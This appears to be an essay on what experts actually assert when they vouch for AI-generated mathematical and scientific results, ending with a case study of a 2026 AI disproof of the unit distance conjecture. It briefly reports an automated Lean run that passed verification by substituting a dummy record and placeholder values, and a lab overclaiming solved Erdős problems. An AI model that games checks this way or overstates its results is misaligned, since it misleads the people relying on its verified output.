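# Why experts vouch for AI-produced results outside their own specialism

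## What an expert asserts by vouching for a result

When a laboratory announces that its AI system has produced a proof, found a software vulnerability or made a scientific finding, few people can check it, so reporters and the laboratory itself ask well-known experts what they think. An expert who says publicly that the result holds, or that it matters, vouches for the result. That statement is an endorsement, and the person or body that gives it is the endorser.

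Researchers have always relied on others to vouch for results, since nobody can check everything they use. But a remark like "this looks like a real breakthrough" can mean several different things, and an expert may have good grounds for one claim and no opinion on the others.

### Five claims in one remark

An endorsement of an AI result can contain any of these:

- The result is correct: the proof has no gap, the vulnerability is real, the effect exists.
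- What somebody checked is what the laboratory claims. This is fidelity. A proof can be flawless and still prove a weaker theorem than the one in the announcement.
- The result is new.
- The result matters to people in the field.
- The AI system found it without human help.

In the unrefereed essay *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist who also attempts mathematics, similarly splits a journal referee's work into correctness, fidelity, significance (including novelty), understanding and credit. Until recently, journal referees rarely had to consider whether a machine had worked alone.

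These five claims are easily confused. Suppose a laboratory announces that its model, working alone, has proved a forty-year-old conjecture about which shapes can tile the plane. A reporter sends the announcement to a famous geometer, who reads it and replies that people in her field have wanted this for decades and that a proof would be a major advance. She is right, but she has vouched only for the result's importance if it is correct. The newspaper runs the headline "Top mathematician hails AI breakthrough". Most readers will now believe that she has checked the proof, that it settles the conjecture as everyone understands it, that nobody had proved it before and that the model had no human help.

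Her remark could still be true if any of these beliefs were false. The proof might fail at a lemma on page 31. It might cover only convex shapes, when the conjecture is about all shapes. A paper from 1988 might already contain the argument. The laboratory's staff might have given the model the decisive idea.

Checking these things takes different people. Someone who works on tilings could catch the bad lemma, given enough time. Comparing the theorem with the conjecture is much quicker, but it takes someone who knows what the conjecture says, and spotting the 1988 paper takes someone who knows the literature. Nothing in the proof shows whether a human helped the model, and the laboratory has the logs of the model's work. An outside expert who says the model worked alone without having seen those logs is repeating what the laboratory said.

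### Who can check, and what counts as a check

A specialist here is someone who does research on the problem or with the methods used, and who could find a subtle error. The geometer in the example is a near-specialist, an expert who knows some of the tools but does not work on the problem.

The gap between a specialist and a near-specialist is larger than outsiders tend to assume. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, by the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen (2023), draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, and on more than a hundred referee reports. One interviewee reckoned that for some papers "maybe five people in the world" can read through all the details. Another described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from having thought about the problem before that the difficulty had to be there. A near-specialist can be a superb mathematician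 and still not know to look there.

Verification is a check that would probably have come out differently had the result been wrong. Much of what people call checking does not meet this definition. For example, getting the same number by re-running a laboratory's analysis script on its own data says little about whether the finding is true, because a script with a mistake in it will give the same wrong number every time.

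How a result is verified depends on its kind. For a proof, a specialist or a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step on which the conclusion depends, and someone confirms that the theorem proved is the one announced. For a vulnerability, someone other than the finder runs a reproducer (an input or script that triggers the flaw) on their own copy of the software and sees it misbehave as the report describes. For an experimental claim, another group repeats the experiment, or measures the same thing by an independent method, and gets the same result.

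A plausibility judgement is an estimate that a result is right or wrong, which the expert bases on how it looks and how similar claims have fared, without checking it. Fukui's essay gives an example. Fukui had sent a number theory journal a long paper on 3 × 3 magic squares, grids in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The paper claimed to prove that no such square consists of nine different square numbers, which is a well-known open problem. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that this one was very unlikely to be an exception. If Fukui really believed the argument, the reviewer added, he or she should write it out in Lean.

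Fukui did so, with AI coding agents doing most of the typing, and this exposed a step that the manuscript had never proved. So the reviewer was right. Fukui still calls the verdict a forecast rather than a finding, and the definition of verification explains why. The reviewer would have written the same letter if the paper had been one of the rare correct proofs. The forecast was a good one because it was based on a long record of failures, but it contained no information about this argument beyond the kind of paper it was in.

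### What peer review does and does not check

Peer review is the usual way of getting specialists to look at a result. A journal editor sends the manuscript to one or more researchers in the field, called referees, who advise on whether to publish it and usually remain anonymous to the author. Many people, including scientists, consider work checked only if it has passed peer review.

Peer review is newer than scientific journals, though people often assume the two are equally old. The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces the assumption to a 1971 sociology paper that credited Henry Oldenburg, founding editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, with consulting referees from the start. Oldenburg made the decisions himself. Written reports began after 1831, when the English polymath William Whewell proposed that two Fellows of the Society should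 report on each paper. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper and disagreed so strongly that they struggled to draft a report both would sign. In the following decades, referees told the editor whether a paper contained anything obviously embarrassing, but nobody necessarily expected them to judge whether its findings were true.

For another century editors could choose whether to use referees. In 1936 Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist, and the editor showed it to a referee, who criticised it. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the manuscript to specialists, and took it elsewhere. Baldwin (2017) explains in *In referees we trust?* that his surprise was reasonable, because the journal had handled his previous submission without a referee and did not systematically referee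 all papers until the 1960s. *Nature* introduced peer review in 1973 and *The Lancet* in 1976, according to *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research*, a history of the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*.

Peer review became a mark of legitimacy for reasons that had little to do with catching errors. In the 1970s, members of the US Congress attacked National Science Foundation grants as frivolous and wanted more say over them. Scientists replied that awarding grants without the judgement of the applicant's peers would violate a core principle of science. Baldwin (2026) argues in *In Referees We Trust?* that this defence worked, and that the idea that peer review guarantees the trustworthiness of science in general took hold from there.

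Referees outside mathematics mostly have to take the data on trust. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said, "You don't go into someone's lab and verify all of their techniques." Baldwin quotes Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the scientific publisher PLOS, as saying that peer review of a paper means in practice that "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major ..."

A mathematics referee is in a better position, because the proof is in the paper and reading it closely is a way of repeating the work. This is slow. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated an average of eight to ten hours per paper, compared with reported times of two to six hours in other disciplines, and some had spent weeks. Partly because checking takes so long, editors usually ask for only one report on correctness. At the most prestigious journals, they first collect quick opinions, which are short judgements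 of a paper's importance. They often ask a famous mathematician for the opinion and a less famous one to check the proof.

Even referees seldom read a paper line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, scrutinise the places where they expect trouble and skip the parts they think they could prove themselves. One found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and admitted, "I simply believed the second part because it was very plausible." *Accepted proofs* (2023), an essay by an analytic number theorist, similarly describes a referee who has met a type of argument before and concentrates on the details most likely to cause concern. A referee's report is therefore often based partly on verification and partly on a judgement of plausibility.

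Referees can be quite frank about the mixture in their reports. In Greiffenhagen's collection, one referee certifies that everything is correct, another writes "The proof is correct I think", and a third admits to not checking everything in detail but is "quite comfortable with the overall structure of the arguments". The editor can weigh these words, but a reader of the journal sees only that the paper was published.

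Editors accept this because they hold the author responsible for correctness. Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed, and one was indignant about junior mathematicians who wait for a journal's acceptance before relying on their own theorems: "if you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?" Holding the author responsible assumes that the author knows the paper far better than any referee could, but there may be no such person for an AI-written proof. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had written with Anthropic's model Claude. Fukui recounts that Alpöge openly said he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. He could vouch for the proof because a computer had checked it, whereas journals have traditionally relied on the author's knowledge of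 the paper.

Accounts differ on how much assurance refereeing adds. Nathanson (2008), in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth*, wrote that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed. Someone reads the introduction and the statements of the results, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems OK. This is one mathematician's impression, offered without data. Kevin Boudreau, who reviewed the research on peer review in general for the National Bureau of Economic Research, concluded that the evidence does not support the common view that it is highly ineffective. The editors who spoke to Greiffenhagen fall somewhere in between. One called refereeing at minor journals "almost non-existent", and several said that a published paper carries no guarantee of being right, yet almost all of them trusted refereed papers more than unrefereed ones. One said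 that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". The editors put more weight on whether a result holds up when other mathematicians later try to use it.

### An endorsement that does not assert correctness

arXiv, the online repository where mathematicians, physicists and others post papers, often before any journal has refereed them, uses the word "endorsement" for something much smaller. A newcomer needs an arXiv endorsement before submitting a first paper to a subject category. Someone who has posted enough papers of their own in that area, between three months and five years earlier, can give it.

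arXiv tells these endorsers outright that the process is not peer review, and that it does not expect them to read the paper in detail or verify that the work is correct. They should know the author or see the paper, and satisfy themselves that the paper suits the category. They should refuse an author who does not know the basic facts of the field, or whose work has no connection with current research. The endorser's decision stays private between the endorser and arXiv's administrators, so it is not even a public statement.

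arXiv endorses some authors automatically. Since January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute has not been enough by itself to qualify. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, an author may qualify with both an institutional address and a registered claim to an earlier arXiv paper. Those who don't qualify have to find a willing endorser, preferably someone they know personally.

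Monperrus, a researcher who receives many such requests, and more of them because of generative AI, has published a three-step protocol for answering them. Monperrus first asks for a link to a verified LinkedIn profile, which is a check on the person rather than the paper. An endorsement, as Monperrus understands it, signals that the author is a legitimate researcher whose submission is appropriate for the subject area. An endorser who signals this asserts none of the five claims. A newcomer with a wrong proof of a famous conjecture could obtain an arXiv endorsement without the endorser breaking any rules.

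## When trusting another expert's check is reasonable

Suppose the geometer in the tiling example calls a colleague who works on tilings. He has spent three weeks on the AI system's proof and tells her that it is correct. She has not checked the proof herself, and some of the steps would be beyond her. Is it reasonable for her to believe the theorem now? If she then vouches for it in public, does her endorsement give anyone a further reason to believe it?

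### Believing without the evidence

Philosophers call the geometer's position epistemic dependence: she has good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it. The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such a belief can be perfectly rational. Applied to the geometer, his argument runs like this:

1. The specialist has evidence for the theorem, because he has followed the proof. The geometer has none.
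2. The geometer has good reasons to believe that the specialist has this evidence. She knows his work and knows how long he spent.
3. Someone who has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons for a claim also has good reasons to believe the claim.
4. So the geometer has good reasons to believe the theorem.

The third step is the one that needs defending, and Hardwig defends it even for people much less equipped than the geometer. A layperson may not have done the research, may be unable to learn how, and may be unable to judge or even understand the evidence. Hardwig puts himself in this position with relativity, which he believes although he lost a "desperate" struggle with freshman calculus. He argues that it would be absurd to count beliefs as rational only when people have evidence for them themselves. A complex culture knows far more than any one person can check,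 so most people's beliefs would then be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

Hardwig also thinks the outsider should not overrule the specialist. The geometer can raise an objection to the proof, but only someone with the specialist's training can judge it, and she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. She can still consider whether the specialist has a stake in the result, is protecting a colleague, or is unwilling to admit a mistake. Hardwig points out that such doubts matter more to an outsider than to the specialist's peers, who can ignore his motives and test the argument.

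The argument does not guarantee that anyone has checked the result. Hardwig grants that an outsider can have good reasons to trust an expert who has none for his own claim. If the specialist had only skimmed the proof and was too embarrassed to say so, the geometer would still be reasonable in believing him, and a reporter in believing her. But a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and in this case nobody would have it.

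Many philosophers would object that even in the good case the geometer does not know that the theorem is true, because on the usual view knowledge requires adequate grounds, and she could not follow the proof. Hardwig replies with the example of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements of charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events. Hardwig writes that many co-authors on a paper like this do not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. So if knowing the result requires holding all the evidence, nobody knows it.

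He sees two ways out and leaves the choice to the reader. A person may be able to know something "vicariously", without the evidence, or the knower may be the community, so that each physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". Someone who rejects both has to accept that much of modern science is not knowledge, which is a lot to give up to keep the usual view. The geometer can avoid the dispute by saying "People who work on tilings have checked this", a claim she can support whichever account of knowledge is right.

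Hardwig returned to the subject in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). Rolin's *Trust in Science* discusses one theme of that paper, that gathering evidence often takes too much time and money for one scientist to do alone. Scientists therefore have to trust one another, and Hardwig described this trust as "at least partially blind".

### What an outsider can find out about a specialist

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought "blind" was too strong a word. The geometer lacks the specialist's reasons for believing the theorem, but she can have her own reasons for thinking his are good. Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and he listed five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.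 An expert from outside the field can use all five, and can use some of them better than a layperson could.

A listener may be persuaded by an argument because she follows it and sees that the premises support the conclusion. A listener who follows very little may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first probably knows more. The geometer can do some of both, since she can read the parts of the proof that use her own tools and ask the specialist sharper questions than a reporter could. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. The warning applies even more to an AI system's answers about its own proof, because language models are fluent whether or not they are right.

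Appraisals include degrees and academic posts, by which established experts certify that someone has mastered a field's methods. Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers to a field's main questions from knowing what evidence exists and what the leading researchers make of it. A near-specialist often knows a good deal about who thinks what, so she can pick the right person to ask about a proof that she could not judge. But her own credentials certify that she is good at geometry, and a newspaper reader cannot easily tell that they do not extend to this proof.

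Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest kind for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference could arise without anyone lying. The geometer can find out whether the laboratory chose the specialist and whether it paid him. She will have more trouble detecting a bias that everyone in the field shares, because the people she would ask share it too.

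Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2001 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether it happens. People who know no astronomy can therefore check how often astronomers' predictions come true. Reports of software vulnerabilities are somewhat similar, since someone who could never have found the flaw can watch the program crash. Errors in proofs do not become visible to everyone in this way, and because referees are usually anonymous, outsiders seldom know how often a particular specialist has passed a wrong proof.

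### Whether a second endorser adds evidence

A laboratory that puts several well-known names beside a result is offering the remaining kind of evidence, agreement from other experts. Goldman doubts that the number of names means much by itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people makes it no more credible than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same source.

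A small calculation shows what a second name can add. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a reader gives a newly announced AI proof a probability of 0.60 of being correct. The odds are then 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5 to 1. A specialist who reads such proofs endorses 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so his endorsement is 9.5 times as likely if the proof is correct. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio:

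1.5 × 9.5 = 14.25, and 14.25 / 15.25 ≈ 0.93

Hardwig would not count the endorsement as evidence for the theorem, because he reserves that word for what helps establish that the theorem is true, such as the proof. In the calculation, the word has a looser meaning and covers anything that is more likely if the theorem is true. Hardwig says that most of his argument holds under either definition, as long as one accepts that the outsider's reasons depend on the specialist's.

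Now the geometer vouches for the proof as well. If she only repeats what the specialist told her, her endorsement is equally likely whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.93. It would stay there even if fifty more people repeated him. The ratio is also 1 if she repeats only 80% of his endorsements, as long as she does so just as often when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

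Suppose instead that she checks the proof independently. She is less good at this than the specialist, and endorses 80% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.67:

14.25 × 2.67 ≈ 38, and 38 / 39 ≈ 0.97

Raising the probability that the proof is correct from 0.93 to 0.97 cuts the chance that it is wrong by more than half, from about 6.6% to 2.6%.

This assumes that she would catch 70% of the wrong proofs that the specialist has already missed, which are likely to have the subtlest errors. If she endorses 60% of them, the ratio falls to 80/60 and the probability reaches only 0.95. The starting probability matters even more. For a problem like Fukui's magic squares, where almost every claimed proof has failed, a reader might start with a probability of 0.02. The specialist's endorsement then raises it to only about 0.16, and the geometer's independent check, at the original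 80% and 30%, raises it to about 0.34.

A second expert's check can be useful without being entirely separate from the first expert's work. Goldman describes two ways it can add something. The second expert can reach her conclusion without relying on the first, as when two laboratories run different experiments on the same question. Or she can start from his reasons, think of objections he never considered, and find that those objections fail. The second way seems more realistic for a near-specialist, who may know from her own area how this type of argument tends to go wrong.

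The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that readers should assume two experts are independent unless they hear otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same area often take their views from the same third person. When nine mathematicians sign one document about an AI result, as they did for the unit distance problem in geometry, a reader cannot count nine checks without knowing who read what.

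### Followers who choose well

Some philosophers think Goldman undervalues the opinions of people who follow others. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an "illegitimate assumption". Someone who is good at choosing whom to follow may still add something.

Jennifer Lackey made a similar argument in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates it with a logic exam in which Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. If Chad double-checks the answer before copying it, his agreement clearly adds support for it. Lackey argues that his agreement also adds support if he checks only that Beth is good at logic, because an onlooker may be unsure of Beth's ability and now has a second opinion on it. If Chad copies blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey attributes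 this to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

The invented numbers can show how much it helps to choose a source well. Suppose the specialist's 10% rate of endorsing wrong proofs is an average across specialists. Four in five are careful and endorse only 5% of wrong proofs, one in five is careless and endorses 30%, and both sorts endorse 95% of correct ones. The geometer can tell which sort this specialist is, though the reader cannot. She would never repeat a careless specialist's verdict, so when she repeats his, the reader learns that he is careful. The ratio for his endorsement becomes 95 to 5, or 19, and the probability that the proof is correct rises to about 0.97. She has added almost as much without opening the proof as she did by checking it.

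Barnett accepts that a follower like this can be informative but explains it differently. On his account, a second opinion is completely dependent on a first, and so adds nothing, when anyone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. Readers therefore learn something from the geometer's endorsement only if they don't already know whether she trusts the specialist. They learn her opinion of him, which she could have given without mentioning the theorem. So a geometer who has not read the proof would help readers more by saying "I asked him, and he is the most careful person in the field" than by saying "the proof is correct".

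Opinions can also be predictable when nobody copies anyone else. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if they all learned the method separately, their unanimous verdict on one chicken is no better evidence than a single person's, because the method would have given all of them the same answer. Similarly, if ten mathematicians each gave an AI-written proof to the same AI reviewer and reported that it had found no error, their reports would be far from ten checks. They might amount to slightly more than one, because an AI reviewer can give different answers on different runs.

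A person can be more reliable than each of her sources without adding any information to theirs. If the geometer asks three specialists and reports the majority view, she may well be right more often than any one of them, but a reader who has already heard from all three learns nothing new from her.

### Testimony among mathematicians

Mathematicians also depend on one another's checks, even though a proof is on the page for anyone who can read it. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, start from the fact that mathematicians cite published results without checking the proofs in detail. They call this knowledge by testimony, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematics is uniquely certain. Its certainty depends partly on what the referees checked, and Greiffenhagen's interviews show that referees often skip parts of a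 proof.

Mathematicians seem to make up for this by relying on more than one expert. According to Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, many will not build on a theorem whose proof they have not checked until several experts say they have checked it. The explanation, which fits the calculation well, is that experts with different backgrounds and preferences check the same proof in different ways, so each one who finds no error makes a substantial error less likely. This is also the best case for asking near-specialists to look at an AI proof, since they may test it in places where the specialist did not think to look, but it applies only if they read the proof themselves.

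In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which others read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their claim that only "a tiny fraction" of the theorems published each year come to be understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians. The three concluded that formal verification of computer programs would never play the part in software that proofs play in mathematics.

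The paper started a long argument. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered it at the time in a *Letter to the Editor* and later commented that it made some excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions about program verification. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agreed that proof is a social activity but said this was no reason to reject formal verification, which could make the collaboration easier.

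In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton, two of the original authors, apply the thesis to AI. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and said that Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while reading one takes as much human attention as ever, so OpenAI has in effect asked mathematicians to sort its output without pay.

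One of DeMillo and Lipton's three arguments against letting a Lean check replace human readers is that somebody has to write the definitions, which can be wrong. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces says that corners minus edges plus faces always equals 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians needed another century to say precisely which solids the formula covers. An AI system that misstates a condition can produce a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. DeDeo and Duede (2026) support the general point in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*. People try a formal definition on test cases to see whether it means what it should, which gives good evidence but not certainty. However, DeMillo and Lipton overreach when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Proof assistants had already succeeded with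 at least one. DeDeo and Duede cite a project led by Johan Commelin that produced a machine-checked proof of a difficult theorem by the Fields medalist Peter Scholze.

Another argument is that the checker itself needs checking. Using Lean still requires trusting its core program, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton point to invalid AI-generated proofs that Lean accepted in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. But human referees are fallible too, and an endorsement can be strong evidence without being certain. Readers need to know how often Lean accepts a wrong proof compared with how often a specialist does, and the essay doesn't include that comparison.

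Their last argument is that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct, because mathematicians learn only whether it was verified and gain no technique to use elsewhere. This may be a good reason to care less about such a proof, but it is not a reason to doubt the theorem. An endorser who is asked only whether the result is correct needs only a reliable verdict.

DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI laboratories test themselves by picking one theorem, submitting an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sending someone who can explain the result and take questions from the floor. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts without certifying that the results are right, so any laboratory could try this. The audience would learn whether anyone at the laboratory understands the proof, and might spot a definition that does not mean what it should.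 For a long proof, though, they would mostly be judging how well the speaker handled objections, and a good speaker might finish without anyone asking about a lemma deep in the proof.

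## Who checked what in the unit distance result

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and that "a group of external mathematicians" had checked the proof. Nine of them signed a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), which gives a shortened proof under all nine names, followed by comments from each person. From these comments, readers can learn more than usual about which of the nine checked the proof and which were vouching for something else.

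### The conjecture and the counterexample

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface, and how this maximum grows with n. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős found that a finer grid does better. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains this with a grid whose points are 1/5 of a unit apart. A point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps right and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge has 12 partners at this distance, instead of four. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16. With larger grids and well-chosen spacings, the number of partners per point keeps rising, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even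 n^0.0001.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for some constant C, the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) once n is large. Since C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, if the conjecture were true, the count would eventually stay below n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ > 0.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* disproves the unit distance conjecture. It proves that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n, n points in the plane can have at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. The paper gives no value for δ, but Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) soon showed that δ = 0.014 works. At that rate, doubling n raises the average number of points at distance 1 from each point by about 1%. The true growth rate is still unknown, and the best upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

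The counterexample changes the kind of number that makes up the grid. Each point of Erdős's grid can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős took larger and larger pieces of this grid. The model instead used richer number systems, called number fields, and made them more complicated as the number of points grew. The counterparts of whole numbers in such a field correspond to points in a space of many dimensions, which can be pictured as a stack of f separate planes, with each number marking one spot on every plane. With suitable fractions added, these numbers form a grid with a great many steps whose length is exactly 1 on all f planes at once. The construction takes a bounded piece of this grid and keeps only the spots on the first plane, where any two points that differ by one of those steps are exactly one unit apart.

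The piece contains n points, where n is at most e^(Bf), and each point has on average at least e^(γf/2) partners. B and γ are positive constants that stay the same as f grows. The average number of partners per point is therefore at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n.

### Why the proof needed two kinds of expert

Most research mathematicians could follow that calculation. The difficult part is showing that γ is positive, which means that the number of unit steps grows fast enough.

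The proof starts with 2^(tf) candidates, where t is a fixed number of primes that factorise conveniently in every field used. It sorts the candidates into classes, and only candidates in the same class combine to give unit steps. There are at most H^f classes, so the fullest one contains at least (2^t/H)^f candidates. This number grows with f if 2^t is larger than H, so the proof needs an infinite sequence of ever larger fields in which t and H stay fixed and meet this condition. The counterexample depends on the existence of such a sequence, which follows from Golod–Shafarevich theory, a body of work from the 1960s on infinite towers of number fields.

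Discrete geometers, who study arrangements of points, lines and shapes, knew the unit distance problem well, but few of them work with infinite towers of number fields. Algebraic number theorists know about such towers, but two who signed the companion paper, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never come across the problem. Thomas Bloom, another signatory, thinks this helps to explain why nobody had found the counterexample. To find it, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the tower theory well enough to finish.

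*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an automated attempt to write the proof in Lean that failed at this division. Lean's mathematical library contained almost none of the number theory the proof needed, so the system used a dummy record in place of a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, although it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run then got stuck because the later geometric steps needed those fields.

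### What the nine signatories say

According to OpenAI, an AI grading system first assessed the model's answer and rated it correct with high confidence. The company's researchers, including the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, then examined it and sent a rewritten draft to outside mathematicians. The table lists what the nine mathematicians say about their part, mostly in the companion paper.

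| Signatory | Background | What they say they checked | What they endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Combinatorics; co-wrote a 2025 paper on unit distances under other ways of measuring distance | Nothing specific | An "outstanding achievement" that settles a long-standing problem |
| Thomas Bloom | Combinatorics and number theory; runs the Erdős problems website | Examined the construction; calls the original proof "completely valid" | Solves a problem for which Erdős offered $500; teaches something new about discrete geometry, with reservations |
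| Timothy Gowers | Combinatorics and automatic theorem proving; Fields medallist | Says he lacks the number theory for "a detailed assessment" | A milestone in AI mathematics, good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* |
| Daniel Litt | Algebraic and arithmetic geometry; knows the tower theory | Correctness, at OpenAI's request | Correct, clever and exciting in itself; leaves further comment on its interest to others |
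| Will Sawin | Number theory, algebraic geometry and combinatorics | Nothing in the companion paper; told a reporter that he had worked through each step | No overall verdict in the companion paper; explains why people missed the idea |
| Arul Shankar | Number theory; new to the problem | Read the proof and the model's reasoning; does not mention checking each step | A beautiful idea, cleanly executed; shows that AI can have original ideas |
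| Jacob Tsimerman | Number theory; once tried briefly to build a counterexample | Nothing specific | Would accept it for any journal |
| Victor Wang | Number theory; had heard lectures on the problem | Says that verification went smoothly, but not which part he did | Shows the power of using a sequence of ever larger fields |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Number theory; new to the problem | Nothing specific on correctness; points out earlier work that the AI's paper should have cited | A beautiful application of number theory |

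Only Litt says in the paper that he was asked to check correctness and did so. He quickly convinced himself that the argument was correct. Sawin told Gizmodo, in *An OpenAI Model 'Disproved' a Famous Math Conjecture*, that he had read the argument trying to understand each step and that there was "definitely nothing wrong" with it.

The others are harder to classify. Shankar, Tsimerman and Wood could all have found an error in the number theory, and are unlikely to have praised a proof they doubted. But readers can't tell from someone calling a proof beautiful whether that person tested the hardest step or, as referees often do, trusted the parts that looked right. All nine also put their names to the shortened proof, which the abstract calls "human-verified" without saying who verified it.

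Bloom's unqualified statement that the original was valid deserves some extra weight because of his record. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI staff claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom was among the experts who pointed out that humans had already solved them.

Gowers begins by saying that he cannot assess the disproof in detail. Later he writes that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion. These statements are consistent, because someone giving a quick opinion assumes the proof is correct. Gowers was well placed to judge the result's importance because he had worked in combinatorics for decades and had thought a little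 about this problem himself.

He could form a view of the result's importance from the theorem's statement, without seeing the proof. When he first heard about it on a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning he learned from an email that the model had found a counterexample. He was relieved, because he could more easily imagine a computer doing that, by trying lots of things and getting lucky, than proving the conjecture.

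Litt's position is almost the reverse. He vouches for the solution's correctness but leaves further comment on the solution and its interest to others, because he says the mathematical context is "quite far from my expertise". Journals also often ask one person to judge correctness and another to judge interest.

Press reports did not make this distinction. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* lists Gowers among the mathematicians OpenAI contacted "to verify" the proof. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* credits all nine with having "verified, shortened, and commented on the proof".

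The companion paper's signatories also lent support to the claim that the model worked alone, which they could not fully check. Gowers writes that the model solved the problem with no human intervention beyond training it and setting the problem, and Litt calls the result autonomous. They had seen an edited version of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's paper reprints the prompt and the model's final answer. But only the company knows what its staff did before and during the run. Sawin told Gizmodo that outsiders did not know how much computing power OpenAI had used or how many problems it had tried. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch asks whether to call the proof AI-generated or, as the AI critic Gary Marcus had argued, merely AI-assisted. Gasarch finds the question hard and settles on "AI-generated"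 because he trusts Alon and the other signatories. They are highly qualified to judge the theorem, but they were relying on OpenAI for the claim that the model worked alone.

### Rewriting a proof as a way of checking it

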